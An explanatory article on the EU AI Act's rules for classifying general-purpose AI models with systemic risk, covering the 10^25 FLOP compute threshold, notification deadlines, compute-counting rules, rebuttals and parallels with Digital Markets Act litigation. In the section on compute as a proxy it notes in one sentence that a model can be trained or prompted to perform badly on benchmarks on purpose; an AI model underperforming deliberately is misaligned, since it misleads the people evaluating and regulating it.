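# How the EU AI Act classifies general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

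## The law, the bodies and the order of steps

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of member state governments, adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Most of it regulates AI systems, meaning finished products, according to their use. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as border control, requires disclosure for chatbots and deep fakes, and sets no rules for the rest.

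A separate chapter covers the models underneath those products. Under it, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has duties, and providers of the most capable models have more. The legal name for these most capable models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", shortened here to systemic-risk models. The "high-risk" label has little to do with this class, because it applies to uses and not to models. Companies, independent scientists, officials of the European Commission (the EU's executive), national authorities and judges all help decide which models belong to the class or what follows from it. Governments that wanted to make an international decision about AI capabilities would need a similar way to establish what a model can do, and the EU's is already law.

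### The terms

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into many different products. A model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, according to the FAQ of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, which matters when companies keep their strongest models in-house.

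The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition contains no fixed score or list of dangerous skills, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve. A model could meet it on the day of release and fall short two years later without having changed.

Systemic risk is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model into the products that others build on it. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples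 lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, unintended loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory and non-binding introduction, has a longer list that also includes offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints the recital in its annotated copy of the provision, *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

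A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Placing on the market is the first supply of the model, paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission also counts some models that a company uses only in its own processes as placed on the market, if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model does not automatically take on a provider's duties, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models.

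### Two routes into the class

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives two conditions, either of which is enough to classify a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. Under point (a), the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), the Commission decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a), taking into account criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, such as the number of users and the size of the training data.

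Point (a) seems to call for testing a model's capabilities, but paragraph 2 lets the law presume high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used to train the model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform on numbers. In recital 111, the legislators called training compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and described the figure as an initial one, which the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power granted by the Parliament and the Council. Either of them can block the rule by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period. At the end of July 2026, the threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 FLOP, and no benchmark had been added.

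Since the threshold only raises a presumption, a model trained with less compute can still meet point (a) if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Its provider would then have to notify the Commission in the same way. But Article 51 does not specify the tests or who should run them. That is probably why classification depends mostly on the threshold, which the legislators intended as an aid.

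Point (b) fits a little awkwardly with the definitions. They make systemic risk specific to high-impact capabilities, yet the Commission may classify a model as having systemic risk because its impact is equivalent, which seems to allow for a model of middling ability that a very large number of people use. Recital 111 supports this wider reading by treating significant market impact through reach as a separate ground. The Commission's 2024 questions and answers also support it, saying that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools).

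Classification is a model's legal status as a systemic-risk model, and designation is a Commission decision that gives a particular model that status. A model trained above the compute threshold gets the status by operation of law, without any decision, and its provider must notify the Commission. The class can therefore have many members even if the Commission has designated none. The route also affects how a provider can contest the status. Only a provider whose model the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria has an express right to request a reassessment later. A provider whose model met the threshold can contest the status when it notifies. To go to court, a company generally needs a decision to challenge, such as a designation, and the presumption alone is not one.

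### The bodies

The provider acts first and holds nearly all the information, including how much compute it has used, what its own tests have found and when it plans to release the model. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, but it is not legally a separate agency. Article 3(47) describes it as "the Commission's function" of supervising AI, and all references to the AI Office in the Act count as references to the Commission. A designation is therefore a Commission decision, whichever officials prepared it.

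The scientific panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office. The panel may send a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The Commission may designate a model after such an alert, but Article 52 does not require it to.

The AI Board is made up of representatives of the member states and advises the Commission. In some matters, such as assessing a code of practice, the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Articles 51 and 52 give the Board no role in classifying a model.

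National market surveillance authorities check products in each member state, including most AI systems. But under Article 88 of the Act, only the Commission has authority over general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, repeats this in a recital.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, reviews the Commission's decisions. A company normally starts in the lower court, the General Court, where it can ask the judges to annul a decision that affects it.

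### The steps and their deadlines

Article 52 of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure. A model above the compute threshold normally goes through steps 1 to 4, but a case can also begin at step 5 or 6.

1. The provider establishes that its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or that it will. In practice this mostly means estimating whether training will pass 10^25 FLOP, and the answer may be clear long before training ends.
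2. The provider notifies the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. The notification must contain the information that demonstrates this.
3. With the notification, the provider may submit a rebuttal. It has to show, with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
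4. The Commission considers the rebuttal. If the arguments fall short, it rejects them and the model counts as a systemic-risk model. Article 52 sets no time limit for the answer.
5. If the Commission becomes aware of a model that presents systemic risks and that nobody has notified, it may designate the model. Again there is no time limit.
6. The Commission may also designate a model on the Annex XIII criteria, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.
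7. Six months after a designation under step 6, at the earliest, the provider may ask for a reassessment. It needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months.
8. The Commission ensures the publication of a list of systemic-risk models and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information.

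The only deadline in this sequence is the two weeks, which applies to the provider. The six months are a waiting period, also for the provider. Article 52 sets no date by which the Commission must rule on a rebuttal, act on an alert or publish the first version of its list. Companies are releasing models every few weeks, so a slow decision could arrive after the model has been replaced.

### What the status brings, and from when

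All providers of general-purpose AI models have to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's chart, sets out these basic duties next to the four that Article 55 adds for systemic-risk models. Providers of systemic-risk models must:

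- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
- monitor, report and address serious incidents;
- protect the model with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Providers that release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two basic duties, on documentation and on information for downstream companies. Under Article 53(2), they lose that exemption once the model is classified as having systemic risk.

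Systemic-risk status does not create a licensing requirement. The provider must notify the Commission, but nothing in Articles 51, 52 or 55 makes it wait for an answer before it continues training or releases the model. By contrast, the Act requires some high-risk AI systems to pass an outside conformity assessment before they go on sale. A provider of a systemic-risk model tests the model itself and decides whether to release it. The Commission can intervene afterwards with its enforcement powers, which include formal information requests and fines.

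The Article 55 duties are so general that most of the working detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the Code to 10 July 2025, eight days before the Commission's guidelines on the scope of the providers' obligations. A provider that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets its duties. Under the chapter on safety and security, the provider writes its own safety framework and sets its own risk tiers, or levels of dangerous capability. However, in the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, which manufacturers get by following an official harmonised standard.

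The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, with the dates given in the European Commission's FAQ. The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, so nobody could fine providers for breaking them in the first year. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. As of October 2026, a model released in September 2025 must therefore already comply, while an equally capable one released in July 2025 still has until the 2027 deadline.

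The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), did not change Articles 51, 52 and 55, the Annex XIII criteria or the August 2027 date. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a binding act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The Omnibus also entitles the AI Office to adequate resources and makes it the sole supervisor of more of the AI systems built on general-purpose models.

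## A model trained above 10^25 operations: the provider's notification

Suppose that a company plans to train a general-purpose model and to sell access to it in the EU. It has 16,000 accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models train, and each can perform at most 10^15 floating-point operations per second. The engineers expect to get 40% of that peak on average, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The cluster then delivers

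16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

At that speed, the run passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. The company has reserved the cluster for 60 days, so the run will finish at about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company can work this out before training starts, and moderate errors in its assumptions are unlikely to change the conclusion. Utilisation would have to be about 12%, rather than 40%, for the 60-day run to end below the threshold.

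### When the two weeks begin

The two-week notification period in Article 52(1) can also start on the day when "it becomes known" that a model will meet the condition. Recital 112 explains that training takes a lot of planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a provider can know before training ends that its model will pass the threshold.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts, since they will already have planned the training by then. This is the main run, which gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. The guidelines don't bind providers or the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

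Assume that our company commits the cluster on 1 February 2027 and starts training three weeks later.

| Date | Event | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company commits the cluster and budgets 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 0 |
| 15 February | Last day to notify | 0 |
| 22 February | Pre-training starts | 0 |
| 12 March | The run passes the threshold | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 23 April | The run ends | 3.3 × 10^25 |

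If the two weeks began only when the training run passed the threshold, the company could wait until 26 March to notify the Commission, when the run would be more than halfway through.

It is less clear on which day a company "knows". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, covers this question among others. It draws on published research, data on existing models and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, and the views in it are the researchers' own. They considered six moments at which a company learns more about its compute use, from infrastructure planning (three to twelve months ahead, and very uncertain) to the end of training (certain, but too late to prevent anything). They chose the moment when the company commits its resources to the run, but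 they put it a few days before training in one passage and three or four weeks before in another.

A company that commits its cluster only five days before training starts has until the ninth day of training to notify the Commission, and by then our run would be halfway to the threshold.

A company whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP has to keep tracking its compute use throughout the model's life. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts, including work after release, as part of the same model. If a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^24 on it a year later, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the company has to notify the Commission.

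### What counts towards the total

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. According to recital 111, this covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data written by another model). The European Commission thought it impossible to list every such activity and adopted a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They must always include compute that directly updates the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

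The compute a company uses to generate synthetic training data counts toward the total if the public has no access to the data. This includes discarded samples, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. A company that merges several models or starts from existing parameters also counts the compute used to produce them.

Providers may leave out compute spent on:

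- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help only through what people learn from them;
- the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing model's outputs;
- auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

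Some of these distinctions look easy to exploit. As the guidelines are worded, a company that published its synthetic data would no longer have to count the compute used to generate it. The Commission exempts such data because nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public material, which is probably true.

Erben and colleagues would have left reusable synthetic data out of the compute count. A company can store it and train different models on it, so they see generating it as closer to building a dataset than to training a model. They also note that one finished example can take very different amounts of compute, depending on how strictly the company filters. The Commission chose the stricter rule, which seems easier to defend now that companies rely more on generated data.

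### Estimating and reporting the figure

The European Commission accepts any method of estimation and describes two. The hardware-based method is the one in the opening example:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak performance of each chip and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

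The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model itself requires. For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter is active at every step, the Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter for each token on the way forward through the model, and about four on the way back, when training works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens would need about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, close to our hardware estimate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

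The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's own best judgement, and the provider should document its assumptions. Our company's true figure could therefore be anywhere between 2.3 and 4.3 × 10^25, all of which is above the threshold. The margin matters more for a company that estimates 9 × 10^24, because its true figure could be nearly 1.2 × 10^25, yet under the guidelines it is only expected to monitor its compute use.

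Erben and colleagues wanted providers to use both methods and report the geometric mean. They found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models. A large gap could alert the regulator to an error or omission. The Commission had advice from the JRC's expert pool when it wrote the guidelines, but it asks for only one method.

The notification requires little information. The provider reports the compute to two significant figures, for example "2.3 × 10^25 FLOP", and explains how it calculated the number, including any approximations. Our company could do this in a page. Erben and colleagues recommended adding the type and number of chips, the expected utilisation, the training schedule and the basic architecture. They also suggested a second submission after training and a third once the model is final, because a notification sent before training cannot include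 test results. The guidelines provide for only one notification. Unless the provider disputes the classification, the Commission learns from the notification that a large model is coming, but very little about the model's capabilities.

### When somebody else modifies the model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained, and the Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. The European Commission considers it a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

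For our model, a third of the training compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the same 16,000 chips about 20 days. Few outside firms would use that much compute to modify someone else's model, and the Commission says that few modifications may meet the test at present. A firm that meets it becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, so it must notify the Commission and comply with the Article 55 duties.

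If the modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold as the test instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or six days on our cluster. A firm without the original figure therefore becomes a provider sooner, which gives it a reason to ask the developer, although the developer may consider the figure a trade secret.

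The Commission made the test relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. But the test measures only compute, and a modifier can change what a model does with much less compute than the test requires. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that took about 2% of the original compute.

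### How many models pass the threshold

In its most recent count, from mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out. The 33 models come from about a dozen developers, of which only France's Mistral is based in the EU.

Most of the figures are estimates, because companies rarely publish their compute. Epoch labels nine of the 33 as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25, could easily be above or below the threshold. Epoch also counts a model and its later variants as one, so the number of products is higher.

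The legislators didn't say how many models they expected the threshold to cover. Their reference to "the most advanced" models suggests a small group, and Erben and colleagues infer that 10^25 was meant to cover the leading models at the time of drafting. When the Parliament and the Council reached their agreement in December 2023, these included OpenAI's GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. Just over a year later, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch estimates was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 46 times the threshold.

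This means the class now includes models that are not among the most advanced, such as GPT-4, and it keeps growing. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 for three dates up to August 2026. Their estimates were very uncertain, with confidence intervals running from 25 models to about 2,000.

### How good a proxy compute is

The best argument for using compute is that a regulator can know it before the model exists. Benchmark scores come only after training. They depend on how the tester phrases the questions, and a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can in principle check compute without seeing the model, and that more compute costs more money, so the duties fall on well-funded companies. They cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. That is a lot for a university but not for a large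 technology company.

Good evidence also shows that capability tends to rise with compute, at least for pre-training. In a dataset of 231 language models, those trained with more compute predicted text better. The evidence is weaker for later training stages. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute helps predict average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single one. This is a problem if the systemic risk comes from a single ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

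The threshold misses several kinds of capable model. Distillation is the clearest case, because the guidelines don't count the parent model's compute toward the smaller model's total. A company could train a model with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, then use it to train a smaller one with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model may keep much of the parent's ability, but it wouldn't be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

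Post-training, the work that follows the main training run, has also become more productive. Erben and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to post-training, and the gains in reasoning were disproportionately large for the compute used. A model just under the threshold can therefore improve considerably without crossing it.

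Computation used to run the model after training doesn't count towards the threshold. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better with more computation for these steps. Erben and colleagues regard this computation as outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers, since the customer often decides how much to use. They accept that it may let smaller models reach advanced capabilities. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini, were probably below 10^25 FLOP.

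A newer model may need less training compute than the one it replaces. The American company Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Its predecessor, Inflection-2, used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and did worse on a range of benchmarks. Epoch still listed Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that a better model must have used at least as much compute. That may well be right here, but it is a risky assumption in general because training methods improve.

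Erben and colleagues answer most of these objections by pointing out that the Commission can designate individual models below the threshold. They would therefore not lower the threshold to catch efficient small models, because that would also bring in a great many older ones. I find this persuasive as far as the threshold goes, but it leaves the Commission to find the hard cases itself, since no provider has to report a model just because it is unusually efficient.

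CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, raises the more basic objection that "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" depart significantly from the technologically neutral definition of AI systems on which legislators first built the Act.

### Moving the threshold

The Commission doesn't seem to have used its power under Article 51(3) to change the threshold by delegated act. It had adopted no such act when it wrote the guidelines in July 2025, and the threshold was the same a year later.

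Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because the same ability takes less compute every year, but the number of models is also growing and the AI Office can only examine so many, which is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP, with reviews twice a year, so that the class holds roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Our company's model would then no longer meet the presumption.

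Even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, roughly the number Epoch had counted above 10^25 in mid-2025. By 2030 the median is over 200, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. These projections leave out variants of the same model and models that never become public.

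One alternative Erben and colleagues discuss is linking the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 operations. It would rise automatically as training runs grew, but companies couldn't plan for it, and the leading developers could influence it through what they chose to disclose.

A delegated act is also slow to take effect. The three-month period for objections alone is longer than our training run, so if the Commission adopted a new threshold on the day the run began, the run would probably end before the threshold applied. A company planning its next model needs to know the threshold well in advance, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a non-binding forecast of future thresholds.

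The JRC has also looked at measuring capability directly instead of using compute. One study in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks into a single measure of capability to identify models with high-impact capabilities. This measure is closer than compute to what Article 51(1)(a) describes. It can't replace an estimate made before training, but the Commission could use it to check the classification once a model exists.

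### The public list

As of early October 2026, the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires does not appear to be on the European Commission's website. The Commission's page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list, and the Commission doesn't appear to have said how many notifications it has received.

There could be far fewer notifications than models above the threshold. Providers that were training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025, for release after that date, had two weeks to notify the Commission. Most of the models in Epoch's count were already on the market by then, and their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

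The lack of a list is a problem for firms that modify a model without knowing its compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, their limit is the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP mentioned above. If it isn't, their limit is a third of the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which our cluster would reach in an hour and a half. The duties are lighter in the second case, but the firm depends on the original provider to find out which case it is in.

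### Who checks the figure

No one routinely checks a provider's compute figure. The provider chooses the method, estimates the compute and judges whether the estimate is within the 30% margin. The AI Office can send an information request for the supporting documents, and a provider that fails to notify risks a designation and a fine.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the AI Office compare the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, and perhaps a third based on the energy used in training. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This check can catch careless mistakes, but the provider supplies all the inputs, so it could pass by falsifying them consistently.

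The AI Office could also estimate compute from a model's benchmark scores, as Epoch does. Suppose our company reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^25, an understatement by a factor of 3.7. In Epoch's test of its method, errors of up to a factor of 5 were within the normal range, so the scores alone wouldn't prove the understatement, but they might justify an information request.

Cloud companies would be a better source, because they record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. But Erben and colleagues doubt that the Act gives the Commission the power to demand these records, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that providers could volunteer the records as proof. Some developers own their data centres, so the cloud company and the provider are the same firm. The remaining check is the provider's own staff. The engineers who ran the training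 know how long it took, and Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches.

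## A provider that disputes the classification: rebuttals and court challenges

The company with the 60-day training run has to notify the Commission by 15 February 2027, a week before training starts. Suppose it wants to avoid the cost of the Article 55 duties and thinks the systemic-risk label is undeserved. Its training method is a few years old, so it expects the finished model to trail well behind the market leaders. It can argue this in a rebuttal, which it has to send with the notification.

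No EU court has yet ruled on a dispute of this kind. The nearest cases come from two laws on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Both put extra duties on companies that pass a numerical threshold. Several of those companies have gone to court, and most of them lost.

### What the provider has to prove

The burden of proof is on the provider, so the provider loses if neither side has much evidence. Under Article 52(3), in the European Commission's online text, the Commission must reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks.

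A provider could argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, so the presumption based on compute is wrong in this case. Or it could concede the capabilities but argue that they create no systemic risk. Read literally, Article 52(2) covers only the second argument, because it applies to a model that "meets that requirement", meaning the one on high-impact capabilities. That reading would make rebuttals nearly useless, because the provider would have to rule out every kind of large-scale harm, from help with chemical weapons to loss of control, for one of the most capable models in the world.

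The Commission's guidelines seem to allow the first argument. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, the provider has to rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, and anything else that affects the model's actual or expected capabilities. On the first factor, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a stronger case than our company's, which was trained with 3.3 × 10^25. For the second factor, our company could submit test results from smaller versions of the model and a forecast of how the full version will compare with its competitors.

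The "specific characteristics" in Article 52(2) are those of the model, so the cost of compliance, or the benefit to European industry of having another large model, would probably not count. It is less clear whether safeguards would count. A provider might argue that its model refuses dangerous requests and that the company monitors users closely. But Article 55 already requires providers of systemic-risk models to mitigate risks, so if safeguards counted, a provider could escape the duties by saying that it had carried out one of them. Users can also remove some safeguards if the provider publishes the model's parameters. A provider would have a stronger argument if its model had never learned the dangerous skill, for example because the company had left the relevant data out of training.

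The word "exceptionally" is awkward now that so many models exceed the threshold. If every provider with an ageing or inefficient model could win by pointing to better ones, rebuttals would become routine, and the Commission could cite the word to resist that. But high-impact capabilities are relative to the best models of the day, so a provider that shows its model is far behind has a good argument, even if many others could make the same one.

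A company whose very large model can do only one thing, such as forecasting the weather, can argue that the model isn't a general-purpose model. If that is correct, the whole chapter doesn't apply to the model and the company doesn't need a rebuttal.

### Before the Commission answers

Our company has to submit its arguments before training starts, when it has no test results for the model. The guidelines partly address this by considering expected capabilities, but a forecast is weaker evidence than a test, and the provider has an interest in forecasting low capabilities. Article 52 doesn't stop the company from sending its results to the Commission after training ends on 23 April, but the Commission is not obliged to wait for them.

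Article 52 doesn't suspend any duties while the Commission considers a rebuttal. According to Orrick's summary, if the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, it treats the model as a systemic-risk model from the moment the model met the conditions. A provider that does nothing while it waits could therefore have been in breach for months. If it complies and then wins, it will have paid for evaluations it didn't have to run, though it would probably have run some of them anyway. Orrick also notes that the guidelines barely explain how the duties apply before a model is on the market, so it is unclear how much our company would have to do during training.

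Outsiders may never learn of a rebuttal. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not providers' rebuttals or its responses to them. If the Commission accepted a rebuttal, the only public sign might be the model's absence from the list, and even that would not be visible until the Commission published the list.

### Asking again after six months

A provider that loses at this stage has no express right to try again later, because Article 52(5) provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission designated on the Annex XIII criteria. Even a model that the Commission designated under Article 52(1) because nobody had notified the Commission of it does not qualify.

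The limit seems odd, because a model that passed the threshold in 2025 may be unremarkable by 2028. Its provider could ask the Commission in writing to take the model off the list, but Article 52 sets out no procedure for this. The legislators may have wanted the Commission to revisit designations under the Annex XIII criteria because they depend on its own judgement, whereas a model's training compute never falls.

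Where reassessment is available, the provider must give reasons that have arisen since the designation. A large fall in the number of users might qualify, as might a new generation of models far more capable than the designated one. An argument that the Commission misjudged the model from the start would not qualify, so the provider has to make it in court.

The six-month wait also makes the procedure less useful. If the Commission designates a model on 1 March, the provider can ask for a reassessment on 1 September at the earliest. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation on 1 December, the provider cannot ask again until 1 June, and by then it may well have replaced the model.

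### Rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA aims to keep digital markets open to competition. It puts duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms connect businesses with their customers, and these duties apply to particular services, such as an app store or a social network. Article 3 of the DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three sets of thresholds:

- **Impact on the EU market:** an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service available in at least three member states.
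- **An important gateway:** at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- **An entrenched position:** both user figures met in each of the last three financial years.

Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a company above the thresholds may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it "exceptionally" doesn't meet the underlying requirements. The AI Act uses the same words, which the legislators probably took from the DMA, a law two years older.

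Some of these rebuttals have succeeded. In its first round of decisions, in September 2023, the Commission accepted the arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser. It opened market investigations into Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service and Apple's iMessage, and closed them in February 2024 without designating any of the four. *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (Ribera Martínez, 2024) lists all of these successful rebuttals except those for Samsung's browser and iMessage.

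ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, failed to avoid designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. It notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that TikTok was a different kind of service, that it didn't meet all the thresholds and that, in any case, it had rebutted the presumptions. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, gave ByteDance about a week to reply and designated it on 5 September. ByteDance challenged the designation in the General Court, which dismissed the case on 17 July 2024.

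By then, ByteDance no longer disputed the figures. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold. As Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling* (2024) points out, it was the only gatekeeper that didn't meet the turnover test, and it qualified through its market value instead. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release, summarises how the judges dealt with its arguments on each presumption:

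| Presumption | ByteDance's argument | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on the EU market | Its value came mainly from China, and its EU turnover was low | Its value and TikTok's many EU users showed financial capacity and the potential to earn money from those users |
| Important gateway | TikTok had no ecosystem of linked services, many users also used other networks, and it was smaller than Facebook and Instagram | TikTok had quickly reached half the size of each, and young users spent more time on it than on other networks |
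| Entrenched position | It was a challenger, and rivals had copied it with Reels and Shorts | It was a challenger in 2018 but had since strengthened its position despite those rivals |

Bing and Edge also had much larger competitors, both from Google, and the DMA lets the Commission weigh a service against the overall scale of its category. Being smaller than competitors can therefore help a company, but TikTok was already too big for this argument to succeed. An AI company could similarly argue that its model trails the leaders, and the size of the gap would probably matter.

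### How strong the evidence must be

ByteDance said that it only had to raise doubts about the presumptions in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and that the Commission should then open a market investigation. The General Court of the European Union set a higher standard in its *Judgment of the General Court* (2024), requiring a company's case against the presumptions to have "a high degree of plausibility". The judges based this on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA, but they also said that the company doesn't have to disprove a presumption conclusively.

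The General Court was more generous about the kind of evidence, allowing arguments that a company can't express in figures as long as they relate directly to the thresholds. The Commission was wrong to treat ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant because the company had passed the alternative test on market value. According to Ribera Martínez, the Commission was also wrong to dismiss the whole idea of an ecosystem. Neither error changed the result, because ByteDance hadn't backed up its arguments. For example, it showed that people used several social networks but not how intensively they used each one.

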